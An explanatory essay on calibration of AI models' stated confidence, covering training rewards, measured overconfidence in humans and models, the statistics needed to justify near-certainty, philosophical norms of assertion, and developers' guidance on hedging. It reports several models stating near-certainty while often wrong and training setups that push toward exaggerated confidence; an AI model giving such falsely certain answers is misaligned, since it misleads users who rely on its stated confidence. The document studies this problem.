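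Dividing rewards by their standard deviation during training mattered far more than the choice of score. The standard version of the method samples a group of forecasts, subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the models trained on the log score, this division worsened the Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779 and the log loss from 1.542 to 2.127. It made the forecasts too extreme but didn't significantly change how often the outcome given the highest probability was correct.

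We can see why with an event that has a 90% chance of happening. Suppose the model samples two forecasts, 89% and 91%. Their Brier scores are:

| | 89% | 91% | Advantage of the better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.0121 | 0.0081 | 0.004 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.7921 | 0.8281 | 0.036 |

The higher forecast scores better nine times as often as the lower one, but when it scores worse, the margin is nine times as large, so the two forecasts score the same on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal. The higher forecast then scores better on average, and training keeps pushing the probability towards 100%, as it would if the penalty were the absolute difference. With log loss, the division produces the same two advantages, so the choice between the two proper scores makes no difference in this example.

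Ye and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of outcomes, extending Bereket and Leskovec's work on yes-or-no events. With more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes, but in their experiments it made forecasts more extreme. A developer can therefore choose a strictly proper score and still train a model to give exaggerated forecasts. Ye and colleagues left the division out of their main training, as did Turtel and colleagues.

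### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues designed a set of rewards whose penalties for overconfidence range from light to heavy, rather than choosing among standard scoring rules.

A reward favors overconfidence if it penalizes overstating a probability less than understating it by the same amount. Which error it penalizes more depends on how it weights decision thresholds just above and just below the true probability. If the weight rises with the threshold, the reward penalizes overstating more.

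Tan and colleagues' Overconfidence-k rewards give a threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(1 + kt), which falls as t rises. Their Underconfidence-k rewards give it a weight proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − t)), which rises with t. Correctness minus the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so it lies between the two. The average of Kalai and colleagues' threshold exams, with their original stakes, is the strictest, with a weight of 1/(1 − t).

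Suppose a model's answers are right 70% of the time. The average cost of misstating this by 20 percentage points is:

| Reward | Saying 90% | Saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Averaged threshold exams | 0.130 | 0.047 |

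Log loss gives more weight to both ends of the scale, so it doesn't fit on this spectrum. It penalises overstating a probability more than understating it when the probability is above 50%, and does the reverse below 50%, so it favours reports that err towards the middle.

All the rewards in the table except the correctness reward are strictly proper, so a difference between the penalties for overshooting and undershooting matters only when reports miss their target. If a model's reports scatter around an average, and overshooting is penalized more than undershooting, the expected reward is higher when that average is slightly below the target.

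Tan and colleagues measured calibration as accuracy minus average confidence, which is negative for an overconfident model. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four question sets, Qwen 3 4B on two and Gemma 4 E2B on one. The models generally became less overconfident as the reward became stricter. The exception was Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where many answers were in an invalid format. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 was most overconfident with the correctness reward, slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated with correctness minus Brier and with the averaged exams. A strict reward therefore reduced overconfidence without necessarily making the model underconfident.

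The lean may not be the only cause, because the rewards also differ in strength. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes an overstatement only a tenth as much as correctness minus Brier does. It penalizes understatements weakly too, so the model may have stayed overconfident because the penalties were too weak to change it. Separating the two effects would require comparing rewards that lean differently but penalize errors equally on average.

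### When the model gives probabilities directly

The comparison can also come out in favour of the Brier score. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained a model that chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each without writing any text. These figures are more like token probabilities than stated confidence. Gan and colleagues trained it in three ways, with three runs each, and tested it on 10,027 questions:

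| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Firm answers to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 71.6% | 0.104 | 20.0% |
| Log loss plus Brier score | 72.0% | 0.093 | 17.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 0.076 | 21.6% |

The reinforcement learning is a version of Brier training because its average update follows the gradient of the Brier score. After 200 steps on the combined loss, the model draws answers at random according to its own probabilities. Each draw earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. At 90%, a wrong answer earns −0.9 and a right one earns 0.1.

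Average calibration improved as the Brier score replaced log loss, although Turtel and colleagues had found better calibration with log loss. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results conflict. The last column shows that better average calibration doesn't guarantee more caution. Gan and colleagues removed the key evidence from 382 questions, and the model trained by reinforcement learning gave firm answers to these more often than the other models did.

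The model trained with the combined loss assigned a probability of at least 90% to 19.7% of its wrong answers on questions with one correct option. Gan and colleagues don't give this figure for the other two kinds of training.

### Reports beyond 99.9%

The experiments with stated probabilities all used clipping, floors or coarse scales, so none of them gave a wrong report of 99.99% a higher log loss than a wrong report of 99.9%.

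ALPHABET's main model could report exactly 0 or 1, because Ye and colleagues didn't clip the Brier score. But that score hardly changes between 99.9% and 100%, and the prompt told the model to use 0 or 1 only for outcomes that were impossible or certain. If the model avoided extreme reports, it may have been following that instruction, a version of Cromwell's rule, rather than responding to the reward. SanSi's log loss did apply to probabilities above 99.9%, but its model computed those probabilities and didn't state them in words or numbers.

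The main results of these four studies also don't show how often models answered exactly 0% or 100%. They measure calibration in groups ten percentage points wide, so 91% and 100% fall in the same group. A direct test would train one version of the same model on each score, with a scale that extends to, say, 99.9999%, and then count how often each version uses the top values and how often it is wrong when it does.

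## How often are assistants right when they say they are certain?

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. When they said 100%, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

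The next experiment used odds in case people had misunderstood percentages. Participants saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning. For each pair, they picked the more common cause in the United States and stated the odds that they were right.

| Stated odds | Error rate these odds imply | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | about 1% | 27% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% down to 0.0001% | 10% to 15% |

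People who gave odds of a million to one were wrong roughly 100,000 times as often as they implied. A later group was still overconfident after a lecture on how odds work. In another group, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet money on the answers they had given odds of at least 50 to 1, though 12% of those answers were wrong.

The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. They all regularly find out whether their judgments were right. People also tend to be most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on very easy ones.

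### Two frontier models reading the same documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested a leading model from each of six companies on the work of a junior financial analyst. Each model answered 41 questions three times by searching a folder of documents, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

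The September 2026 paper gives details for two contrasting models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. These are their results for answers given at 90% or more:

| Model and folder | Answers at 90–100% | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5, relevant documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
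| Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol's confidence implied that about 1.5% of its answers were wrong, but 17% to 19% were, an error rate similar to that of the people who said 100% in 1977. Fable 5 was well calibrated at the top of the scale when it had only the relevant documents, and somewhat overconfident with the full folder. It did worse just below the top, where only about 65% of the answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right in either condition, though there were only 20 such answers in one condition and 26 in the other.

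GPT-5.6-sol's confidence also hardly changed with the task. On a quiz about reading values from charts, it stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% right, which is good calibration. It stated almost the same confidence about the documents, where it made about six times as many errors. A user who had learned from the charts to trust its "98%" would have trusted it far too much on the documents. Fable 5 also got 97.1% of the chart questions right, but stated only 89.3% confidence on average.

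The accuracies for the documents are probably a little low because the automatic grader rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". A more lenient program changed 46 of nearly 1,500 grades, all from wrong to right. If these changes were spread evenly, they would raise accuracy by about three percentage points, much less than GPT-5.6-sol's gap of about 16. Under the original grades, 72% of the six models' wrong answers with the full folder came with a confidence of 80% or more. A larger regrading, still provisional, lowered that share to about 50%.

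### Overconfidence on hard problems

A model can be badly overconfident without claiming certainty. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict its own success in research mathematics. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. It chose conjectures that it judged to be open and estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and it gave a probability for each.

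An audit removed 13 conjectures that were already settled or unclearly stated. Over about three weeks, the model settled 9 of the remaining 87, and the researchers checked the proofs by computer. The stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
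| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning every conjecture a 50% probability. Its forecasts were still useful for choosing what to try first, because a conjecture it settled had a higher stated probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time. It reduced the one conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

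The way the model chose the conjectures may account for some of the gap. If its estimates contain random errors, the problems it rates most highly will include many that it overrated. The study therefore doesn't show how overconfident the model would be about problems someone else picked.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many subjects, has a similar problem. According to Scale AI's results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. This favors questions that lead models to wrong answers.

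Scale AI asks each model for its confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. An encyclopedia article, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026. The last column shows roughly what each model's error would have been if it had said 100% every time, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

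| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini was the most accurate of these models, but its calibration error was almost as large as it would have been if the model had claimed certainty on every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were right less often but expressed more doubt. Mistakes in the answer key may exaggerate all these errors. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's developers partly confirmed this.

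On easier questions, the same Gemini model was among the best calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions in July 2026. Some needed careful calculation, and others asked for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, picking at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875.

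Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.103, where lower is better, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than picking answers at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored worst at 0.367. A model that stated 100% confidence every time and was wrong 36.7% of the time would get the same score.

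The good models did well partly because they gave low confidence on nearly unknowable questions. They often gave 25%, and were right more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in this test but heavily overconfident on *Humanity's Last Exam*. As with people, calibration seems to depend heavily on how difficult the questions are.

### Small models that are nearly always sure

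Small models tuned to follow instructions hardly vary their stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

In the paper's own test, Gemma 3 4B was nearly certain on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% of all the questions right. Its accuracy when nearly certain was therefore between 56% and 59%. It was 56% if the model got all of the other 2.3% of questions right, (57.2 − 2.3) ÷ 97.7, and 59% if it got none of them right, 57.2 ÷ 97.7. That is well below the accuracy of the people in 1977 and close to the 63% that Damani and colleagues' model achieved after training on correctness alone, when it too was nearly always sure.

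Fine-tuning made Gemma's high confidence more informative. The training data paired each question with a confidence figure based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. After training, the model gave 95% confidence on about half of the test questions and was right on 77.1% of them. It gave 5% on nearly all the others and was right on 22.3% of those. It was therefore overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 5%. Its overall accuracy on the test questions fell to 49.7%.

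An earlier version of this training failed because it left out every question on which the model's most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Almost all the remaining examples had a high confidence figure, so the model learned to state high confidence every time.

### What accuracy lies behind "absolutely certain"?

Few studies measure how often assistants are right when they use particular phrases to express confidence. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what these phrases mean when models write them. They gave models a list of phrases to use and collected their answers to several sets of questions. A program then gave each phrase a score between 0 and 1 and adjusted the scores to predict which answers were right, using log loss to measure the predictions.

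For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answering science questions, the scores included:

| Phrase | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.000 |
| confident | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.000 |

A phrase's score can differ from the accuracy of the answers containing it, because the program averages the scores when an answer contains several phrases and pulls the scores of similarly spelled phrases toward each other. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, log loss would be lowest when each phrase's score equaled that accuracy. The scores therefore don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o was always right when it was "absolutely certain" and right 35.5% of the time when it said "very likely".

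Another reason for caution is that the scores Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o may show only which phrases went with right answers more often, not how often any of them did. Every score is a multiple of 1/31, apart from rounding. Ranking 32 phrases and spacing the ranks evenly from 0 to 1 would produce such scores. If that is how they arose, the 0 for "likely" means only that it came last, and the 1 for "absolutely certain" that it came first.

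"I think" was a slightly better sign of a right answer than "almost certain", although people read "almost certain" as much stronger. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's wording by how people usually interpret it and got an AUROC of 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Answers that sounded more certain were therefore slightly more likely to be wrong. The fitted scores raised the AUROC to about 0.6, which is still a weak signal.

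### When the user claims to be certain

Claims of certainty in a user's message can also change a model's answers. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models statements such as "I am 80% confident that X", then asked whether the user is 80% confident that X. The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true, because the user has just said so.

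The five largest models answered at least 73% of these questions correctly at every level of user confidence from 0% to 80%, whether the user's claim was true or false. When the user was "100% confident", accuracy fell by 18 to 48 percentage points on false claims, depending on the model, but changed by less than five points on true ones. Nguyen and Salim write these drops as percentages, but they evidently mean percentage points, because they also call a rise from 73.9% to 82.4% "8.5%".

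When a user states a false belief, the models often check whether it is true, find that it isn't and then deny that the user believes it. This mistake doesn't mean that a confident user makes the models believe false things. Across all the phrasings in the study, responses that checked the facts in their written reasoning were right on 25.1% of the questions about false claims, compared with 75.8% for the other responses.

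An instruction not to check facts raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for a group of four phrasings that included "I am certain". Nguyen and Salim didn't try the instruction with "100% confident", and they don't establish why 100% has an effect that 80% doesn't. 100% may sound like an assertion of fact, which prompts the model to correct it, whereas 80% leaves room for the claim to be false.

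### How many right answers does an extreme claim need?

A confidence of 99.9% implies no more than one error in 1,000 answers. To see how much evidence that takes, suppose an assistant's answers to some kind of question are wrong at a rate e, and that its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it gives n answers without any error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

Statisticians often rule out an error rate if it would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

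n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

After n answers without an error, we can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small e, ln(1 − e) is about −e.

| Accuracy to support | Answers needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

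To support a claim that an assistant is right 99.9% of the time when it says it is certain, a test needs about 3,000 such answers if all are correct, or about 4,700 if one is wrong. A perfect score on the 200 ConfidenceBench questions would support an accuracy of only about 98.5%, and a perfect score on the 2,500 questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* would support about 99.9%.

In practice the requirement is higher. Repeating a question doesn't provide much new evidence, so GPT-5.6-sol's 123 answers to 41 questions count for less than answers to 123 different questions. The questions also have to resemble the ones users will ask, since a perfect record on charts is weak evidence of accuracy on financial documents. And the answer key has to be more reliable than the assistant. With one wrong entry in 500, as in the earlier example, even a perfect assistant would appear to make about six mistakes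 in 3,000 answers.

Certainty is even harder to justify for a long answer, because every claim in it has to be right. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a single response can mix correct and incorrect claims, so they assign confidence to each claim separately. To be 99.9% sure that 20 independent claims are all right, an assistant has to be about 99.995% sure of each. By the rule of three, it would need a track record of about 60,000 claims without an error to support that level of confidence.

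Hardly any test has enough questions for an assistant's record of right answers to justify a stated confidence of 99.9999%. An assistant needs reasons specific to the claim to justify that figure, such as several independent checks of a calculation.

### Why calibration error misses the difference

With the usual ten groups, ECE treats all answers between 90% and 100% together, so errors within that group can cancel out. Suppose an assistant gives these 2,000 answers:

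| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |
| Whole group | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

The average confidence is also 95%, so the ECE is exactly 0. But answers given at 99% confidence are wrong 9% of the time, not the 1% that this confidence implies, and the assistant is right less often when it is more confident.

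Narrower groups would reveal the miscalibration in this example, but they don't solve the problem near certainty. Suppose an assistant always says 99.99% and is right 99% of the time. It makes 100 times as many errors as it implies, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy, and therefore its ECE, is only 0.0099 however narrow the groups are. Most researchers would regard an ECE of 0.01 as excellent. An assistant with the same accuracy that said 99% would have an ECE of 0, but with a few hundred answers, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.0099 in ECE.

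The Brier score hardly registers this exaggeration either, but log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.092.

The most direct method is to count errors separately for answers given with 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% confidence. Showing that a stated confidence is too high takes far fewer answers than confirming that it is accurate. If an assistant says 99.99% but is right only 99% of the time, 300 answers have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If the 99.99% is accurate, 300 answers have only a 3% chance of containing an error, but confirming that figure would take about 30,000 answers without one.

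## When is it honest to say "certain" or "impossible"?

No test of realistic size could show that an assistant is right every time it says it is certain. But people say "the meeting is definitely on Tuesday" without having been right about 30,000 meetings, and nobody considers them dishonest. Philosophers have proposed several standards for when someone may state something flatly, and they differ on whether claims that are 99.99% likely qualify.

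### Three standards for a flat statement

The best-known standard for assertion is that one should assert something only if one knows it. Timothy Williamson defended it in 1996 and again in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). The standard would explain why "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd even though it could be true, since the second half admits that the speaker had no right to say the first. It would also explain why people challenge a statement by asking "How do you know?"

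His third argument uses lotteries. Suppose a draw has 10,000 tickets and one winner, and a friend who hasn't seen the result tells you, "Your ticket lost." The friend is 99.99% likely to be right, but you could fairly object that they don't know that. Now suppose the friend tells you that the home team won last night, having read it in a newspaper that misprints one result in 1,000. This claim is less likely to be true, but most people would say the friend knows it. On the knowledge norm, then, a probability of 99.99% is neither sufficient nor necessary for a flat statement.

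Whether a speaker keeps to the norm also depends on the facts. If the newspaper did misprint the result, the friend said something they didn't know and broke the norm, although Williamson would say they weren't to blame. Two assistants could have the same evidence and use the same words, and only the one that turned out to be right would have kept to the norm.

Williamson's theory also conflicts with Cromwell's rule. He holds that a person's evidence is everything they know, so anything they know has a probability of 1 on that evidence. He avoids the stubbornness that worried Lindley by letting people lose evidence. Someone who knows a result from reading it in the newspaper may stop knowing it after learning that the newspaper is unreliable, and its probability then falls below 1.

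Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Certainty* (2008) argued that people should assert only what is certain. "It's raining, but it isn't certain that it is" sounds about as odd as Williamson's example, and people can apparently know things they aren't certain of, like a student who hesitates but remembers the right answer. Stanley's kind of certainty depends mainly on the strength of the evidence, so feeling sure isn't enough. If certainty required a probability of 1 under Cromwell's rule, this norm would forbid almost every flat statement. Bob Beddor's *New Work for Certainty* (2020) also links assertion to certainty, but avoids this result by arguing that much of what people ordinarily know counts as certain in the right context. A claim with a probability of 99.99% could then count as certain in a conversation about football but not in a pharmacy.

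The third standard is that words should convey the confidence the speaker has. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to think and behave, includes a version of this standard. Under it, the friend may make either claim if the wording matches their confidence, so they should sound slightly surer about the lottery ticket than about the football.

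| | "Your ticket lost" (99.99%) | "The home team won" (99.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | Not as a flat statement | Yes, if the report is right |
| Certainty norm | Not as a flat statement | Depends on the context |
| Matching words to confidence | "Almost certainly" | Almost as strong |

### Turning the third standard into a score

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* applies this standard to language models. The researchers sample several answers to a question and measure the model's confidence in a statement as the share of samples that don't contradict it. Another model then rates how sure the statement sounds. The score is 1 minus the gap between that rating and the model's confidence, averaged over ten equally weighted confidence bands.

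A model that always sounds completely certain scores about 0.5. If its confidence is 5% in one band, 15% in the next and so on up to 95%, the gap between how certain it sounds and its confidence averages 50 percentage points. Three instruction-tuned models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on a difficult set of factual questions, and between 0.55 and 0.59 when prompted to express uncertainty. Fine-tuning the models on their own sampled answers, rewritten with hedges that matched their confidence, raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.79. For one model, accuracy on three question sets fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points.

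The scale they used for hedges assigns "certain" to every confidence above 90%. A model at 91% and a model at 99.99% should both say "certain", although 91% confidence implies an error rate 900 times as high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "virtually certain" for probabilities of at least 99%. That range still runs from one error in 100 to none, so matching words to confidence can determine what to say at 99.99% only if speaker and listener have agreed on a scale.

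Another weakness is that a model counts as fully confident if it gives the same wrong answer every time, so it gets a perfect score for calling that answer certain. The model is sincere in the sense that its words match its confidence, but the reader still ends up with a false belief. Readers can rely on a sincere claim of certainty only if the model is also calibrated.

### What "certain" means

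Peter Unger argued in *Ignorance* (1975) that "certain" is an absolute term, like "flat". If one surface is flatter than another, the second has some bumps, so it isn't flat. Almost any surface has bumps under a microscope, so almost nothing is flat. In the same way, if someone could be more certain of one thing than of another, they aren't certain of the second. Someone who is 99.99% confident in a claim isn't certain of it, because they could be 99.999% confident in another. Unger concluded that hardly anyone is ever certain of anything. Since he thought that knowledge requires certainty, he also concluded that hardly anyone knows anything.

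David Lewis replied in 1979 that this argument changes the standard partway through. A road can be flat by cyclists' standard, and pointing out bumps visible only under a microscope introduces a stricter standard without showing that the cyclists were wrong.

Peter Lasersohn gave a different account of loose speech in *Pragmatic Halos* (1999). Suppose someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock when she arrived fifteen seconds later. Lasersohn considers the sentence strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose, and nobody is misled. Words like "exactly" leave less leeway, so "Mary arrived at exactly three o'clock" might be unacceptable when the plain version is fine.

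His account extends to "certain". A speaker can say "I'm certain the shop is open" without ruling out that a burst pipe nobody has heard about has closed it. Speakers add "absolutely", "100%" or "zero chance" to remove that leeway, as they do with "exactly". An assistant can therefore often say "certainly" honestly at 99.99%, but "there is no possibility whatever that I'm wrong" would be false at the same probability.

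When people call something impossible, they usually mean impossible under certain conditions. Mathematicians say that it is impossible to trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler. This theorem needs no hedge because it mentions the permitted tools. "It's impossible to get from London to Paris in an hour" is true of trains but not of fighter jets. The honest fix is to add "by train", since "almost impossible" would only make the statement vaguer.

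The comparison with clock time is imperfect because people share a rough sense of how much leeway "three o'clock" allows, but not of whether "certain" means one error in 50 or one in 50,000. A listener who needs a more precise time can also look at a clock. Loose talk is harmless only when speaker and listener allow for about the same error, and an assistant talks to millions of people who may interpret "certain" differently.

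### Why hedging everything is no better

An assistant that added "but I could be wrong" to everything would often mislead people, even though the words would always be true, since any system can make a mistake. Listeners assume that a speaker mentions a doubt for a reason. Someone who asks whether Paris is the capital of France and hears "I believe so" may reasonably wonder why there is any doubt.

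Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers. It is 99.9% reliable on 900 of them and 60% reliable on the other 100. About 41 answers are wrong, and 40 of those are in the smaller group. A user has time to check 100 answers.

- If the assistant hedges only the shaky answers, the user checks those and finds about 40 of the 41 errors.
- If it hedges all 1,000, the user has to pick at random and finds about four.
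- If it hedges none, the user also finds about four.

Hedging every answer is as uninformative as stating every answer with certainty. It is also tempting because it gives the assistant's developer some protection against complaints. Anthropic considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and calls this "epistemic cowardice."

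An unnecessary hedge may make the user spend a minute checking, whereas false certainty about a drug dose could kill someone. High stakes are therefore a reason to demand more evidence before sounding certain, but they don't justify hedging a claim once that evidence is there.

### How readers take certainty and doubt

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people questions with language models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' default explanations, people thought the answers were more reliable than they were. The researchers then varied how sure the model sounded, and people gave higher estimates when the explanations expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When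 the wording reflected the model's own token probabilities, people's estimates were more accurate.

An assistant can therefore convey certainty just by writing more, even if it never uses a word like "certain". A long, fluent explanation of a doubtful answer would break the third standard even if every sentence in it were true.

Hedges also change what people do. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This may be because readers take an impersonal hedge to be about the state of medical knowledge, while "I'm not sure" gives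 them a reason to doubt this particular source.

In experiments by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024), people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers contained an expression of certainty. For most readers, then, leaving out the hedge may have almost as much effect as adding "definitely". The same researchers found that the people whose preferences developers use in training tend to give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty. A reward model trained on such preferences would push an assistant towards unhedged statements, whatever its pretraining loss had been.

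Tao and colleagues collected human readings of hedges on a larger scale. They had four leading models write 40,000 answers at five levels of confidence, then had five people rate how confident each of 10,000 answers sounded, from 0 to 100. They discarded ratings far from the average of the most careful raters, keeping only 12,762 of the 50,000. The final set of 1,622 sentences therefore understates how much ordinary readers disagree. Only 64 of those sentences come from the highest level of confidence, so the set provides the least evidence about the wording most relevant to claims of certainty.

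They used these ratings to train a small program that estimates how confident a sentence sounds, and compared the result with accuracy on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions:

| Model | ECE with a plain question | ECE when told to hedge if unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Asking the three models to hedge improved all of them, though the worst barely changed. Even the best was still off by about 19 percentage points on average.

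Readers can disagree about how sure a sentence sounds, and an average hides that disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the confidence a sentence conveys as a spread of probabilities, narrow if readers agree and wide if they don't. It then calculates how far readers would have to revise their beliefs on learning the truth, giving more weight to beliefs they share. Wrong answers that sounded about 81% sure, with close agreement, scored 2.93 on this measure. Right answers that sounded about 45% sure scored 0.55, and wrong answers that sounded 66% sure, but with wide disagreement between readers, scored 0.49. The formula gives high scores to shared false confidence by design, so these figures aren't independent evidence of harm. The readers in the experiment were also language models, whose readings may differ from people's.

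### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks answers from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

In the document's examples, a model asked for the MD5 hash of "hello" should simply give the 32-character string, which appears in many programming tutorials. Adding "If I remember correctly" before the right hash is a minor issue, but giving a wrong hash is a violation. A model asked for the hash of "gremlin", which it probably hasn't memorized, should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes.

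Like the knowledge norm, this ranking judges an answer partly by whether it turns out to be right. A model that is only 80% sure of a hash is being honest when it hedges, but if the hash is right, the hedge still counts as a flaw. The ranking also doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it drops the hedge. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, as we can see by giving them points:

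| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 1 | −3 |
| Hedged answer | 0.8 | −1 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, a hedged answer beats no answer when 0.8p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above about 56%. Dropping the hedge gains 0.2 points if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so it pays when

p/(1 − p) > 2/0.2 = 10

This means a probability above about 91%. If a confident wrong answer lost 2,001 points instead of 3, the five outcomes would stay in the same order, but the model would have to be about 99.99% sure. OpenAI lets these penalties depend on the situation. As a rule of thumb, it says a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and it asks for more explicit warnings when a mistake could cause serious harm.

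OpenAI also advised against percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. It preferred "I think" for a leading guess that could well be wrong, "I don't know" when there is no leading guess, and rounded figures for uncertain quantities, such as "over 100" or "100–150" rather than 127 for the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age. Avoiding percentages is sensible if the model's percentages are badly calibrated, as many models' are. But it also means that ordinary users rarely see the numbers that a calibration reward would train, and can't tell 99% confidence from 99.99%.

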